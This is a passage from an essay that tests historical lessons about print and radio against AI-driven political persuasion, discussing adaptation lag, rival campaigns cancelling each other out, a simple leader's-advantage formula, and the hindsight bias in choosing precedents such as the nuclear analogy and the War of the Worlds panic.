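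Two of the five lessons assume that people's preparedness catches up with the medium. One is that a new medium does the most damage while people are unprepared, and the damage falls as they learn. Of the five, this lesson depends most directly on a fixed capability. In the simple model of the adaptation lag, people catch up completely only if capability stops rising, so the danger doesn't pass if capability keeps improving steadily. Dewar's advice has the same weakness, because reaching the consequences of one model generation quickly is useful only if the remedies also work on the next.

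The history doesn't fit the lesson very well either. The Thirty Years' War began in 1618, more than 160 years after Gutenberg's Bible, when print was already commonplace by Jarvis's dating. The war had many causes besides print, but if it counts as one of print's harms, the worst came late. German stations had been broadcasting for more than nine years when the Nazis took them over. In both cases the harm depended on who was using the medium and in what political conflict, and people's familiarity with the medium did little to change that.

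Jarvis's comparison with 1480 also assumes that change now takes about as long as it did then. He calls this the most vulnerable point in his argument, because critics tell him everything is moving much faster. He answers that the changes have barely begun. He may be right, but a long transition gives people time to adapt only if they learn faster than the technology changes.

### Rivals gain the same tool

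Jarvis describes Luther and the Pope as conversing through their books and through burning each other's. Neither had exclusive use of the press. Brookings compares Gutenberg's press to open-source software because anyone could copy and improve the design, and every major European city had printers within half a century. If both sides of a dispute use an equally good tool on the same audience, much of its effect cancels out.

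AI may spread in the same way. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. One of them, by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes how Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project. Ord argues that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, important ideas about AI would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. He therefore argues against leaving safety research until the last moment, since a leading team would have little time to spare. The same leaks would also help rival persuaders keep up.

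Cancellation requires the two sides to be equal, which is different from requiring the tool to be fixed. The two are connected, however, because a rival who is behind in time is also behind in capability for as long as the tool keeps improving:

leader's advantage = yearly rise in persuasive effect × rival's delay in years

If the persuasive effect of AI rises by 2 points a year and a rival is six months behind, the leader has an advantage of 1 point. If capability stops rising, the rival catches up within six months. A town that got its first printing press twenty years late could buy one about as good as its neighbour's, but a campaign that always uses last year's AI model remains at a disadvantage while capability keeps rising.

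The advantage can also come in jumps. If one campaign had used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and its rival the March 2025 version on the same voters, and the effects simply subtracted, the rival would have come out about 3.5 points ahead among the people who talked to both. This matters little for campaigns that text strangers, because if 1.7% of voters reply, the lead is 0.06 points across everyone they text.

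The greater danger is that an audience hears only one side. On German radio, rival parties couldn't cancel out each other's influence, because the government of the day controlled the news and its opponents couldn't answer on air. Someone who asks an assistant about the economy may similarly hear from only one model, even if other companies have equally good ones. And even if two campaigns' chatbots cancel out each other's effect on the vote, their false claims may still leave voters misinformed about both candidates.

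### Few precedents, chosen by people who know the ending

Even a lesson with a sound mechanism rests on a few cases. Hatz notes three problems that researchers raise about the nuclear analogy, all of which apply to media to some degree. We can't observe what would have happened if someone had acted differently, there may be only one case to learn from, and the surviving record may be biased.

A simple calculation shows how fragile such evidence is. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event from a few earlier cases:

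chance that the next fear comes true = (past fears that came true + 1) ÷ (all past fears + 2)

Orben mentions earlier fears about writing, novels, radio, comic books, television and video games. If all six were false alarms, Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of 1 ÷ 8, or about 13%, that the alarm about the next medium is true. Counting radio as a true alarm because of the 1933 election doubles the estimate to 2 ÷ 8, or 25%. The rule also treats AI as another case of the same kind, which is the point in dispute.

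People choose precedents knowing how they ended, and often with a purpose. According to Pooley and Socolow, CBS celebrated the *War of the Worlds* panic for decades because it helped convince advertisers that broadcasting was powerful, and regulators found it useful as proof that the public needed protection. For most of a century, people cited the broadcast as evidence that a new medium could overwhelm people. Now that those who cite it have learned that the story of the panic was false, it is a favourite example of how people overestimate new media.

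Comparisons can also go out of date. Hatz observes that early research compared AI with the discovery of nuclear fission, while more recent work compares it with later treaties and safety regulation. AI may be developing so fast that the most useful comparison changes before researchers finish studying it. But Hatz argues that a comparison can be valuable when it fails. Many researchers have concluded that a copy of the international nuclear inspection agency wouldn't work for AI, partly because software is harder to monitor than uranium, and some now propose monitoring computer chips instead. Similarly, understanding why AI's worst harm might not come first gives governments a reason not to wait for it to pass.

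Historians could reduce the problem of hindsight by choosing their cases before looking at the outcomes. They could list every medium that newspapers of a given period warned about, including those now forgotten, and decide in advance what would count as a warning coming true. They would probably still find only a few dozen cases, and few if any in which the medium became able to generate its own messages.
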